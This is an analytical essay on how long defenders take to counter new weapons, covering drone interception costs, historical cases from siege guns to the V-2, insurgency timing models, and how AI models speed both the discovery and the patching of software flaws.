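A defender deciding whether to fire should compare the cost of the shot with the damage it would prevent, not with the price of the attacking weapon. If a shot costs *c* and has a probability *p* of stopping a drone that would otherwise do damage worth *D*, firing is worthwhile when *p* × *D* is greater than *c*. A $4 million missile with a 0.9 chance of stopping a $35,000 drone is worth firing if the drone would otherwise do more than about $4.4 million of damage. A drone heading for a power station or a full apartment block could easily do that much.

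Cheap weapons can destroy expensive targets. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones that cost about $117,000 in total. Just Security reports that they damaged or destroyed more than 40 aircraft worth over $7 billion, or about $60 million per drone. American officials counted roughly half as many aircraft hit. Even if the damage was a tenth of the claimed value, it would have been worth firing a $4 million missile at each drone, but large missiles were no help against drones launched from trucks close to the airfields.

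Knowing where a weapon is going can help a defender more than having additional interceptors. In 1991 Kent estimated what 200 Soviet interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of destroying a warhead, could do against 1,000 American warheads aimed at 1,000 targets of unequal value. Firing at warheads at random, they would save 14% of the total value. If the Americans gave up 20 warheads to carry 400 decoys, the share would fall to 11%. Without decoys, if the defenders could tell which warheads were heading for the 200 most valuable targets, the same number of interceptors at the same price would save about 32%.

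A rich defender can also bear a bad ratio, especially if the campaign is short. A British Air Ministry estimate of November 1944 put the cost of the V-1 campaign to Britain at nearly four times its cost to Germany. The British total included damage and lost production as well as the defenses, so this is not a marginal ratio. Britain could bear the cost because the main attack lasted less than three months and the Allies had far more money and industry than Germany. But a government cannot know in advance that a campaign will be short, and this one ended largely because Allied armies captured the launch sites.

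Ukraine is poorer than Russia. Just Security estimates that it spends 40% of its GDP on its military, yet less than half as much as Russia in total. Russia launched more than 54,000 Shahed-type drones in 2025. At $50,000 each, they would have cost at most $2.7 billion, and probably less, because the count seems to include decoys. The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025) cites a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that Russia could make up to 2,700 attack drones a month, or about 32,000 a year. Firing one Patriot interceptor at each of the 54,000 would have cost more than $160 billion, while Ukraine's GDP is only around $200 billion. Shooting them all down with Sting interceptor drones, at $5,000 per kill, would have cost $270 million.

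### When the missiles run out

Price matters less than production when factories cannot make more missiles quickly. If a defender starts with *S* missiles, uses *u* a month and receives *m* a month, the stock lasts *S* / (*u* − *m*) months. Just Security reports that Lockheed Martin built about 600 PAC-3 missiles, the most advanced Patriots, in 2025, and that Ukraine used about 700 in four months of the following winter. Ukraine was therefore using about 175 a month, while world output was about 50 a month. If Ukraine had begun the winter with 500 and received every new one, it would have run out after four months.

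A Patriot fired at a drone also leaves one fewer to fire at ballistic missiles, which interceptor drones cannot catch. If a ballistic missile later gets through as a result, the damage can far exceed $3 million. The Patriot's cost-exchange ratio is much better against ballistic missiles, which by most estimates also cost millions of dollars.

The same shortage appeared in the Middle East. During the twelve-day war of June 2025, American crews reportedly fired 100 to 150 THAAD interceptors, which destroy ballistic missiles at high altitude. That was perhaps a quarter of the American stock, and the United States was buying about a dozen a year, so replacing even 100 would take about eight years. In March 2026 Iran launched hundreds of Shahed drones at Persian Gulf states that had some of the most advanced American defenses outside NATO. Just Security reports that the defenses worked as designed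 but used up their interceptors quickly. An attacker can reopen a vulnerability window this way without changing his weapon, if he can keep firing after the defender's interceptors run out.

The US Navy disclosed in January 2025 that its ships in the Red Sea had fired 120 SM-2 missiles (roughly $2 million each), 80 SM-6 missiles (roughly $4 million each) and 160 shells from their main guns during about fifteen months of Houthi attacks. The United States could afford this, and losing a destroyer would have cost around $2 billion and killed many people. But a destroyer has only about 90 launch tubes and normally has to return to port to refill them. The Navy has not published enough data to calculate its kill rate per missile.

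### Cheap interceptors and their limits

By early 2026 Ukrainian firms could make up to 1,000 interceptor drones a day, according to Just Security, and in February these drones made 70% of the Shahed shootdowns in the Kyiv region. Russia launched an average of about 150 drones a day in 2025, so if each interceptor had a 50% chance of a kill, Ukraine needed only about 300 interceptors a day.

The largest raids are much bigger than the average. On 7 September 2025 Russia launched 805 drones and decoys, which at the same odds would take about 1,600 interceptors in one night, all close to the drones' routes. In March 2026 a two-person crew set a Ukrainian record by shooting down 23 Shaheds in one engagement. If an ordinary crew can shoot down four in a night, Ukraine would need about 200 crews near the routes to stop a raid of that size. It would need several times as many if Russia could choose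 among several regions, because, as with the city defenses of 1964, the defender has to be ready everywhere the attacker might strike. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, called for more trained crews and better radars as well as better interceptors.

Russia has also tried to make its drones harder for interceptors to hit. The Strategist reports that Russia began mass-producing Supercam drones with detectors that sense an approaching interceptor and make the drone swerve. If a similar device on the Shahed cut the Sting's chance of a kill from 0.5 to 0.25, the cost per kill would rise to $10,000, still a fifth of the Shahed's price. But the defenders would need twice as many interceptors, and crews would have to fly twice as many attacks in the same few hours.

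The low price depends partly on foreign suppliers. Nearly 89% of Ukrainian drone makers use Chinese components, and Just Security reports that this supply has been tightening since 2023. Even an interceptor that costs a twentieth as much as its target helps only the units that can get it, and some Ukrainian units wait months for equipment that is out of date by the time it arrives.

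## What made windows short or long

Britain had a defence against daylight bombers ready before the raids of 1940 began, while European towns took about a century to answer the siege gun. The table below compares fourteen cases. The threshold for an effective counter differs from case to case, so only large differences in window length mean much. For the V-1, the threshold is one missile in ten reaching London, while for the U-boats of 1917 it is nine in ten ocean-going ships sailing in convoy. The slowest stage given for each case is a judgment based on the dates.

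| Weapon and defender | First effective use | First counter | Effective counter | Slowest stage | Did the attacker reopen the window? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siege guns, western Europe | 1423 | 1520: 97 years | 1536: 113 years | Devising | No, besiegers relied on surprise |
| Chlorine and phosgene clouds, British army | April 1915 | Within days | Winter 1916–17: about 20 months | Producing and fielding | Yes, with phosgene and denser clouds |
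| U-boats, British shipping | February 1917 | February 1917, on the coal route: under a month | November 1917: 9 months | Using | No |
| Day bombers, London | May 1917 | July 1917: 2 months | August 1917: 3 months | Devising | Yes, by night |
| Mustard gas, British army | July 1917 | March 1918: 8 months | None by November 1918: at least 16 months | Producing | Never closed |
| U-boats, Atlantic convoys | September 1939 | At once | May 1943: 44 months | Producing | Yes, with night attacks and wolf packs |
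| Day bombers, Britain | July 1940 | Ready in 1939: no window | Ready in 1939: no window | Producing and fielding | Yes, by night |
| Radio beams, Britain | August 1940 | From none to 2 months | No agreed date | Devising | Yes, in 1942 |
| Night bombers, Britain | September 1940 | January 1941: 4 months | None by May 1941: at least 8 months | Devising | Never closed |
| U-boats, American coast | January 1942 | Spring 1942: 3–4 months | Summer 1942: about 7 months | Using | Partly, by moving south |
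| V-1, London | June 1944 | At once, by fighters | Late August 1944: 10 weeks | Fielding | Partly, by launching from aircraft |
| V-2, London | September 1944 | None | None by March 1945: at least 6½ months | Devising | Never closed |
| Anti-ship missiles, Israel | October 1967 | By October 1973: at most 6 years | By October 1973: at most 6 years | Uncertain | Not during the 1973 war |
| Small drones, Ukraine | 2022 | Jamming, within about a year | None by July 2026: about 4 years so far | Devising | Yes, repeatedly |

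The median time to a first counter is two or three months. The median time to an effective one is between 8 and 44 months. That range is wide because four windows were still open when the record ended, and the median depends mostly on how long those four would have lasted. Attackers got around a working counter in six of the fourteen cases, three times by attacking at night.

### New science and new construction

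The V-1 and V-2 are the best evidence that a counter takes longer when it needs new science. Gunners could use equipment designed for ordinary aircraft against the V-1, but no weapon at the time could hit a V-2. Warning, daily evidence and commanders' willingness to act were the same in both campaigns, so they cannot explain the difference.

Missing science also helps explain the windows for night bombers and mid-Atlantic U-boats, since defenders needed types of radar that did not exist when the Second World War began. But it does not explain the longest window in the table well. Soldiers were stopping cannonballs with earth by about 1450, and an angled bastion requires geometry rather than new physics. Convoys needed no science, and chaff had existed for almost forty years when the crew of HMS *Sheffield* failed to fire it. A long window is therefore weak evidence that the science was missing.

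Defenders seem to have answered radio beams faster than siege guns because they had less to rebuild. Adjusting a few transmitters is far quicker than rebuilding the walls of every town. The answers to gas and U-boats fall between the two, because factories had to make millions of respirators and shipyards had to build hundreds of escorts.

Construction time explains at most 16 of the 113 years defenders took to answer the siege gun, the years after the new fortresses began to affect campaigns. The expense may also have discouraged small lords from trying earlier. Britain's radar chain and telephone network took years to build but left no daytime window, because work on them started in time. In Ukraine, a workshop can change a jammer quickly, yet the window is still open. Comparing bastions with the British response to German bombers' radio beams can't settle how much construction time matters,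 because the two cases differ in too many other ways. The engineers of 1940 got fresh evidence every night and worked for a rich state that was fighting for survival.

### Warning and evidence

A defender who sees many attacks can learn quickly, as British gunners did against the V-1. Navies saw few missile attacks between 1967 and 1987, and two modern warships were still unprepared when they were attacked with missiles.

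Frequent attacks did not help every defender. Defenders could not stop a V-2 even after months of strikes, and daily sinkings in early 1917 did not lead the Admiralty to check its count of voyages. Armies in Ukraine see more attacks than anyone in the table, but so do the people who design the drones. Attackers often learn what worked from the same attacks that show defenders what failed.

Some weapons might allow no learning of this kind. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, an essay on risks from AI and biotechnology, argues that people usually make technologies safer by releasing early versions and watching what happens, but can hardly do this with a potentially catastrophic technology. None of the fourteen weapons was dangerous enough to end a war in its first use, so the table gives no evidence of how quickly anyone would answer one that was.

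Foresight helped most against the day bombers of 1940 and the Blue Cross gas shells of 1917, because the British had a counter ready for each. They also had early warning of the V-2 rocket, night bombing and the U-boat campaign of 1917, but still had no effective answer when the attacks began. Nothing they could have built in time would have worked against the V-2. In the other two cases, they used the time for something else or did not use it. Surprise did not always mean a slow response. Chlorine caught the Allies unprepared, but their troops had crude masks within days.

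### Acceptance and cost

Britain was slow to adopt convoys in 1917 but not in 1939, apparently because it already had people and procedures in place. The American delay in 1942 lasted nearly as long as the British one in 1917. The US Navy could draw on the British record and 25 years of additional evidence, but these did little to help because it had not itself organized the defense of merchant shipping on that scale.

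Escorts were scarce during both convoy delays, so admirals' doubts cannot fully explain them. The missile cases are clearer, because the crews of *Sheffield* and USS *Stark* had chaff but did not use it. Quick acceptance helped against the V-1, when commanders moved the guns to the coast within days of the proposal. Acceptance does not explain the mustard gas and V-2 cases, because nobody had an adequate counter to accept.

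Hammes (2021), in *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again*, blames the failed attacks of the First World War on leaders who had not recognized how much firepower favored the defender, despite evidence from the Crimean, Boer and Russo-Japanese wars.

Of the possible explanations for speed, cost fits the table least well. The V-1 campaign cost Britain far more than it cost Germany, yet the window closed in ten weeks. Convoys and chaff were cheap, yet several defenders took a long time to use them. Cost matters more to how long a working defense can last, as Ukraine's shortage of Patriots shows. Roadside bombs are another example. An article in the defense magazine War on the Rocks argues that even troops who find and clear most of them remain at a disadvantage in cost and risk, because at best they end up where they started.

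Some of these explanations are compatible because they concern different stages of the response. Missing scientific knowledge delays devising a counter, construction delays producing it, and doubt delays using it. By the judgments in the table, devising was the slowest stage in six cases, producing or fielding in five, and using in two.

### How little fourteen cases can prove

The sample is small and lopsided, with fourteen rows covering about ten weapons. Eleven of the rows fall between 1915 and 1945, and Britain was the defender in ten of them. The rows are also not independent. Gunners stopped the V-1 with equipment meant for ordinary bombers, and a few people, such as Robert Watson-Watt and R. V. Jones, appear in several rows. Even if each of the six explanations were simply true or false of a case, there would be 64 possible combinations, and fourteen cases can cover at most fourteen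 of them. Several explanations also vary together. Defenders who closed windows quickly often had both frequent attacks to learn from and parts that they could alter easily or already had in production.

Fame also distorts the sample. Suppose defenders had an answer to 40 of every 100 new weapons on the first day, took a year to answer another 40 and took five years to answer the last 20. The average window is then 1.4 years. If historians write at length about 2 of the weapons in the first group, 10 in the second and 15 in the third, the famous cases average 3.1 years. Fame can also make windows look shorter. Some cases became famous because the defenders won, and historians may treat a weapon that nobody ever answered as a feature of warfare rather than an unsolved problem.

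The dates are also uncertain. Counting from the French invasion of Italy in 1494 shortens the siege gun's window from 113 years to 42. R. V. Jones and Alfred Price disagreed about whether jamming ever clearly reduced the accuracy of X-Gerät.

A proper dataset would start with a complete list of new weapons, including failures, perhaps covering every type that a group of armies and navies brought into service over a fixed period. For each weapon, researchers would need monthly losses and the number of attacks. They would also date all five stages of the response and treat unfinished windows as censored. Someone who did not know how long each window lasted should judge whether the counter needed new science and whether the organization resisted it. Otherwise, it is easy to find resistance wherever the delay was long. A common rule of thumb calls for about ten completed cases per explanation,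 so testing six explanations would take about 60 closed windows. The table has nine cases, including one in which the window never opened.

### What the timing of insurgent attacks can show

Researchers have larger samples for insurgencies, in which one side attacks hundreds of times and the other keeps adapting. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, studied the days on which American and allied troops died in individual provinces of Afghanistan and Iraq. They fitted the gaps between these fatal days to a formula that factories use for falling production times:

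*τ*ₙ = *τ*₁ × *n*⁻ᵇ

Here *τ*₁ is the first gap, *τ*ₙ is the *n*th, and *b* measures how quickly the gaps shrink. If *b* is 0.5, the fourth gap is half as long as the first. If *b* is negative, the gaps grow longer and the troops are becoming safer.

The team explained the pattern as a race between insurgents (the Red Queen, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in place) and the military (the Blue King). Each time one side adapts, the insurgents' lead grows or shrinks by one step at random. After *n* steps, the lead is typically about the square root of *n*. If the rate of fatal days is proportional to the lead, the gaps between them shrink with *b* = 0.5. If the military never adapted, the lead would grow at every step and *b* would be 1, while if it matched every move, *b* would be 0.

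The fitted values did scatter around 0.5, but some were close to 0 and a few above 1, so the model could accommodate nearly any result in which attacks did not slow down. The more striking finding was that, across Afghan provinces, *b* rose with the first gap in almost a straight line:

*b* = 0.91 × log₁₀ *τ*₁ − 1.25

This allows a forecast from the first gap alone. A province whose first gap is 100 days should have a gap of about 27 days by the tenth, while one that starts at 30 days should be at about 24. The formula puts all provinces at about 24 days near the thirteenth gap, whatever their first gap was. That might reflect insurgents copying one another, as the team suggested. It would also happen if the first gap were largely luck, because provinces with an unusually long first gap would then tend to have shorter ones later, closer to the average. Braconnier (2011), in *Predicting random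 violence by mathematics*, reports that the researchers tested their equation on more than 3,000 fatal attacks worldwide and found a close match.

Critics attacked both the data and the explanation. *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, noted that the study counted 440 fatal bombings in Afghanistan, while the allied command had recorded at least 21,000 bombs that exploded or that troops found. For Iraq the figures were about 1,200 and 86,000. The post also objected that the model left out civilians and that the study barely tested rival explanations. In a September 2011 working paper, *Escalation, timing and severity of insurgent and terrorist events*, Johnson called the critiques fundamentally flawed and described civilians as a third party to the struggle.

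The omitted bombs matter for measuring a vulnerability window because more frequent fatal days could mean that a larger share of bombs was getting through, or only that insurgents were planting more of them. The figures in the blog post work out to roughly 48 bombs per fatal attack in Afghanistan and 72 in Iraq. Researchers could see when a jammer or an armored vehicle began to work if they could follow that ratio month by month.

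The same acceleration can occur without any adaptation by the defender. Clauset and Gleditsch (2009), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, found it among 910 groups. The median gap before the next attack was 124 days after a group's first attack, 35 after the twelfth and 21 after the twenty-fifth. They argue that attacks attract recruits, who form new cells that plan attacks at the same time. Their simulation leaves out the government's response and still predicts *b* = 1, which matches the 1.0 ± 0.1 they measured. Larger groups also attacked more often, although the estimates of size were accurate only to a factor of ten. In a revised version of the paper, they objected that the Red Queen's race had no clear connection to real events. Their explanation is easier to test, but their later gaps come only from groups that survived, and 23% of groups carried out more than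 ten attacks.

Of these studies, Johnson and colleagues' work on Iraq comes closest to measuring a window closing. They found that the gaps in Iraqi provinces stopped shrinking and began to lengthen around the time of the American troop increase of 2007. This shows when the situation improved but not why, since the extra troops arrived alongside other changes. *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2020) uses military records of individual bomb explosions in Afghanistan from 2006 to 2014, which are more direct evidence of whether protection worked. It models both sides as innovating and reports evidence consistent with insurgents learning.

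### Whether the balance rarely changes

Even if windows can last for years, their effects are hard to find in the long history of war. In a 2023 blog post, *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Maxwell Tabarrok argued that this should make people skeptical of predictions that a new technology will favor attackers. Deaths in war as a share of world population have risen and fallen since 1400 without a clear long-run trend, despite the arrival of machine guns, aircraft and tanks. He suggested that the balance between offense and defense is stable because every attacker also has to defend, so a state that invents a better weapon soon needs protection from it.

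Britain and Germany each held back chaff for fear that the other would copy it. Germany had less to fear from submarines, because it had little ocean trade left for the Allies to sink. It also did not have to fear V-2s, since Britain had none.

War deaths are also a poor measure of the balance. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, pointed out that a strong defense can make wars longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. He proposed looking at territory instead, and noted that four states now control about 30% of the world's land. More importantly, he objected that an attacker may need only a temporary advantage. A state that conquers its neighbor while it has the advantage can keep the land after someone invents a defense.

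Fortresses that could withstand siege guns came in the 1520s, too late for many small lords and half-independent towns. In other cases the defenders had enough territory, ships or allies to survive until they found an answer. Britain lost thousands of merchant ships in the 44 months before it contained the U-boats in May 1943, but it still won the war, so the long window caused no lasting change in territory.

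The lengths in the table are compatible with Tabarrok's claim about the centuries. Hammes thinks the balance shifts constantly, and he distinguishes an offensive advantage that lasts throughout a war from a temporary one that ends before the attacker reaches his goals. Most of the windows in the table were temporary. He also argues that technology alone does not shift the balance, since rulers needed the money and organization to make and supply cannon before they could take castles quickly. Lieber likewise concluded that technology only occasionally favors one side.

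The ballistic missile is the hardest case for Tabarrok's argument. Defenders have been trying to stop it since 1944 and still cannot protect a country against a large nuclear missile attack. War deaths do not reflect that weakness because nobody has launched such an attack.

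## Software flaws: where AI already speeds up attack and repair

Unlike the ballistic missile, a software flaw usually has a counter within weeks, in the form of a corrected version of the program called a patch. But attackers can keep using the flaw for as long as people run the old version.

Defenders have to complete four steps. Someone finds the flaw and tells the program's maintainers, who write and release a patch, and then everyone who runs the program installs it. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress update from the AI company Anthropic, describes the usual convention. Whoever finds a flaw publishes it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch appears if the patch comes sooner, which gives users time to update.

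The window opens when attackers first use a flaw, however old the flaw is. In 2026 an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026). If no attacker knew about the flaw, it did no harm in that time.

### How long each step takes

Different organizations time different steps of attack and repair. Anthropic reports how long maintainers took to patch the flaws its model found. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's estimates of how soon attackers strike. Rapid7, a security firm, measures how soon a published flaw is added to the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to use. SecurityWeek reports patching times from Verizon's annual study of data breaches.

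| Interval | Latest figure | Earlier figures |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers patch a serious flaw (Anthropic) | 2 weeks on average, spring 2026 | None |
| Patch released to first attack (Google) | −7 days on average, 2025 estimate | 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 |
| Flaw published to official listing as exploited (Rapid7) | Median 5 days, mean 28.5 | Median 8.5 days, mean 61 |
| Organizations finish patching (Verizon) | Median 43 days, 2025 | 32 days the year before |

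Google's negative figure means that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch. That average doesn't show that such early attacks are now routine, although Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* concludes that they are. The average would also be −7 days if attackers first used nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it. The report's metrics come from investigations of targeted attacks that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, carried out. The average covers only flaws that attackers used, which Rapid7 puts at 0.8% of those disclosed in 2025, up from less than 0.1% in 2022.

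Rapid7's own interval ends when officials list the flaw, which may be well after the first attack. The real interval is therefore probably shorter.

Verizon's figure of 43 days looks too short for a different reason. Abbasi (2026) explains in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that the security firm Qualys supplied more than a billion patching records for flaws on the government's list. Organizations fully patched only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% in 2024. With about three-quarters of the flaws not fully patched, 43 days can hardly be the median for all of them. It presumably covers only the fully patched ones, which makes the delay look shorter. Anthropic's figure of two weeks probably has the same bias, because maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them.

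The rise from 32 days may also be partly due to a change in what Verizon counted. SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances* linked the earlier figure to flaws in devices that connect an organization's network to the internet.

### How fast the models improved

AI probably did not cause most of these trends. Google's average was already negative in 2024, when models could do little of this work alone. Verizon's researchers found that in 2025 exploited flaws overtook stolen passwords as the most common way into a breached network. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, they attribute this more to slow patching than to AI, but expect new models to make it worse.

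The best public measurements of the models' ability come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of self-contained security exercises, each with an estimate of how long a human expert would need. AISI used the results to estimate that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

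In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which would nearly triple it in a year. By February 2026 AISI had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would increase the length nearly sixfold in a year. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

These estimates are least reliable for the longest tasks. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the others. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so these tasks can no longer measure its upper limit. AISI also limits how much text a model can process per task, which makes the models look weaker than they are.

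AISI also builds simulated company networks for models to attack. Its hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median cost of a successful run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

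The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping attackers, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports.

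### Project Glasswing

In February 2026 Anthropic said its Claude Opus 4.6 model had found more than 500 flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and use (TechInformed). Another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, found so many more that the company did not release it to the public. Instead, through Project Glasswing, announced on 7 April, Anthropic gave access to about 50 organizations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, CrowdStrike and Google, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model.

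Anthropic widened access in stages. In June it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). In August it let business customers scan their own code with a successor model, Claude Mythos 5. These customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot give the model other instructions (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026)).

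In the first weeks, the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The table compares its counts from May, copied to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), with the counts it published in November (Anthropic, 2026).

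| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, maintainers received about 150 reports a week and patched about 23. At that pace, clearing the 4,458 reports still unpatched in November would take almost four years.

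That estimate is probably too gloomy, because some reports do not need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had assessed 25 of Anthropic's reports by November. He rejected 19 and rated the other six minor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), that figure includes duplicates and real flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix.

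Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, thinks Anthropic exaggerated the danger. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he traces 442 entries in the public catalog of flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and finds that attackers have used only two. But at Rapid7's rate of 0.8%, they would have used three or four, so the difference could easily be chance. A successful head start for defenders would also keep the number low. Garrity's point about the slow pace of repair is stronger, although he counts only the 217 fixes marked in Anthropic's public ledger, which reveals details only after the disclosure period ends.

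### How long the head start lasted

Other companies caught up quickly by some measures. Within seven weeks of the April announcement, AISI had found that GPT-5.5 had similar ability, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. But Epoch AI, a research group that combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend and GPT-5.5 only two to three months ahead.

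A rival company can refuse harmful requests and monitor its users, so its model does not necessarily help attackers. Open-weight models are a bigger concern because anyone can download them and run them without those controls. AISI found that two recent ones roughly matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the shorter gap held, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. It may take longer because Mythos Preview was so far ahead of the trend.

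A head start of four to seven months is long enough to deal with one flaw. If maintainers take two weeks to write a patch and users take another 43 days to install it, the response takes about eight weeks. But the head start was too short to deal with thousands of flaws at once. By November, nearly seven months after the announcement, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported.

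### Patches that wait for installation

Faster discovery does little for a defender who is slow to install patches. In the eight-week example, having AI write the patch in one day would save 13 of the 57 days, while halving the installation time would save about 21. A released patch helps only the users who install it, and Anthropic does not count installations.

AI is adding to a backlog of patches that was already too long. In Verizon's data, the median organization had 50% more known-exploited flaws to patch in 2025 than in 2024. In spring 2026, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. An organization that receives 30 patches a month but can install only 20 will be 120 behind after a year, even if every patch works.

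The NCSC now advises organizations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days". It also tells them to disconnect old systems that they cannot scan, patch or monitor properly, which may mean losing the services they provide. Haigh said that none of this advice was new and that the necessary tools already existed. Much of the delay therefore comes from slow adoption, as it did when merchant ships went without convoys in 1917.

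Doubt is only one cause of that lag. Some organizations cannot easily interrupt a service to update it, and others have nobody to do the work. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said patching is especially difficult for many providers of critical infrastructure. In IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, she calls it an open question how much the project will help organizations with fewer resources. That is an expert's judgment, but it is supported by the fact that Anthropic gave large technology companies access first.

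These attacks also harm people who run no software themselves. In late November 2026 an AI-assisted attack hit the British department that pays welfare benefits. On the fifth day, millions of claimants still could not use many of the department's online services, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The government had not said who was responsible.

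### Why defenders may gain over time

Defenders can use the same models to write patches, and controlling the code gives them an advantage. Anthropic says its business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model that was already generally available. They patched faster than open-source maintainers mainly because they were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers.

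Checking code before release could help even more, because no one has to write or install a patch for a flaw fixed at that stage. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview for such checks. Anthropic also suggests using models to rewrite old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors, which would remove a whole class of flaws at once.

A simple model shows how the gains could build up. Suppose developers add 1,000 flaws a year to a body of code and fix 20% of the existing flaws each year. The number of flaws settles at 5,000, where fixes equal additions. If checks before release halve the additions and better searching doubles the share fixed, the number eventually falls to 1,250, though about 2,060 would remain after three years.

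The company making this case also sells the tools, and it acknowledges that the transition is dangerous because finding flaws is fast and patching them is slow. Its scanning product still requires a person to approve every patch, so human review limits the pace of repair. The model applies only to the newest version of the code. Equipment whose maker has stopped issuing patches keeps all its flaws, and attackers with better AI models can find more of them.

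## Would AI-speed development shorten or lengthen the window?

AI is most likely to help defenders quickly in software, because making a patch doesn't require a factory. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, cyber conflict is also entirely digital, unlike other kinds of conflict, so developers can generate training data from automated attacks and soon use the results.

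Most of the counters in the historical cases were physical, so defenders had to build them and teach people to use them. AI could speed up some of that work, but it could also speed up the design of new weapons.

### Designing faster and starting sooner

Designing a counter was often the slowest stage in the historical cases, so faster design could greatly shorten some windows. A program that predicted how chemical mixtures would behave might have spared Edward Harrison many of his forty-nine attempts at a filling for the box respirator.

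Design tools help less when the defender lacks the hardware, as Britain did against the V-2. AI might have produced an interceptor sooner, but engineers would still have had to build and test rockets and radars. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI will often need experiments on people or organizations to add to human knowledge, and that the social cost of those experiments limits their speed. Firing test missiles over a desert has a lower social cost, so the argument applies only partly to weapons.

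Defenders might also use simulation to anticipate weapons that do not exist yet and begin work earlier. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. By contrast, self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to gather experience on real roads and could expand trials only as fast as safety allowed.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, argue that a new kind of weapon usually calls for new tactics, and that foresight is limited because both sides discover these tactics partly by trial and error. They expect better forecasts when a technology only adds to the number of existing weapons, as when Britain and Germany competed to build more dreadnoughts after the first one had appeared.

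A simulation also leaves out whatever its designers did not think to include. The British tests of mustard gas on cats had the same weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar mistake in a hospital program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One input was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The program did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases.

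### Adaptation buffers

Defenders may get strong AI systems before attackers do. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. A dangerous ability therefore appears first in a few companies' models and becomes widely available later. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls this delay an "adaptation buffer".

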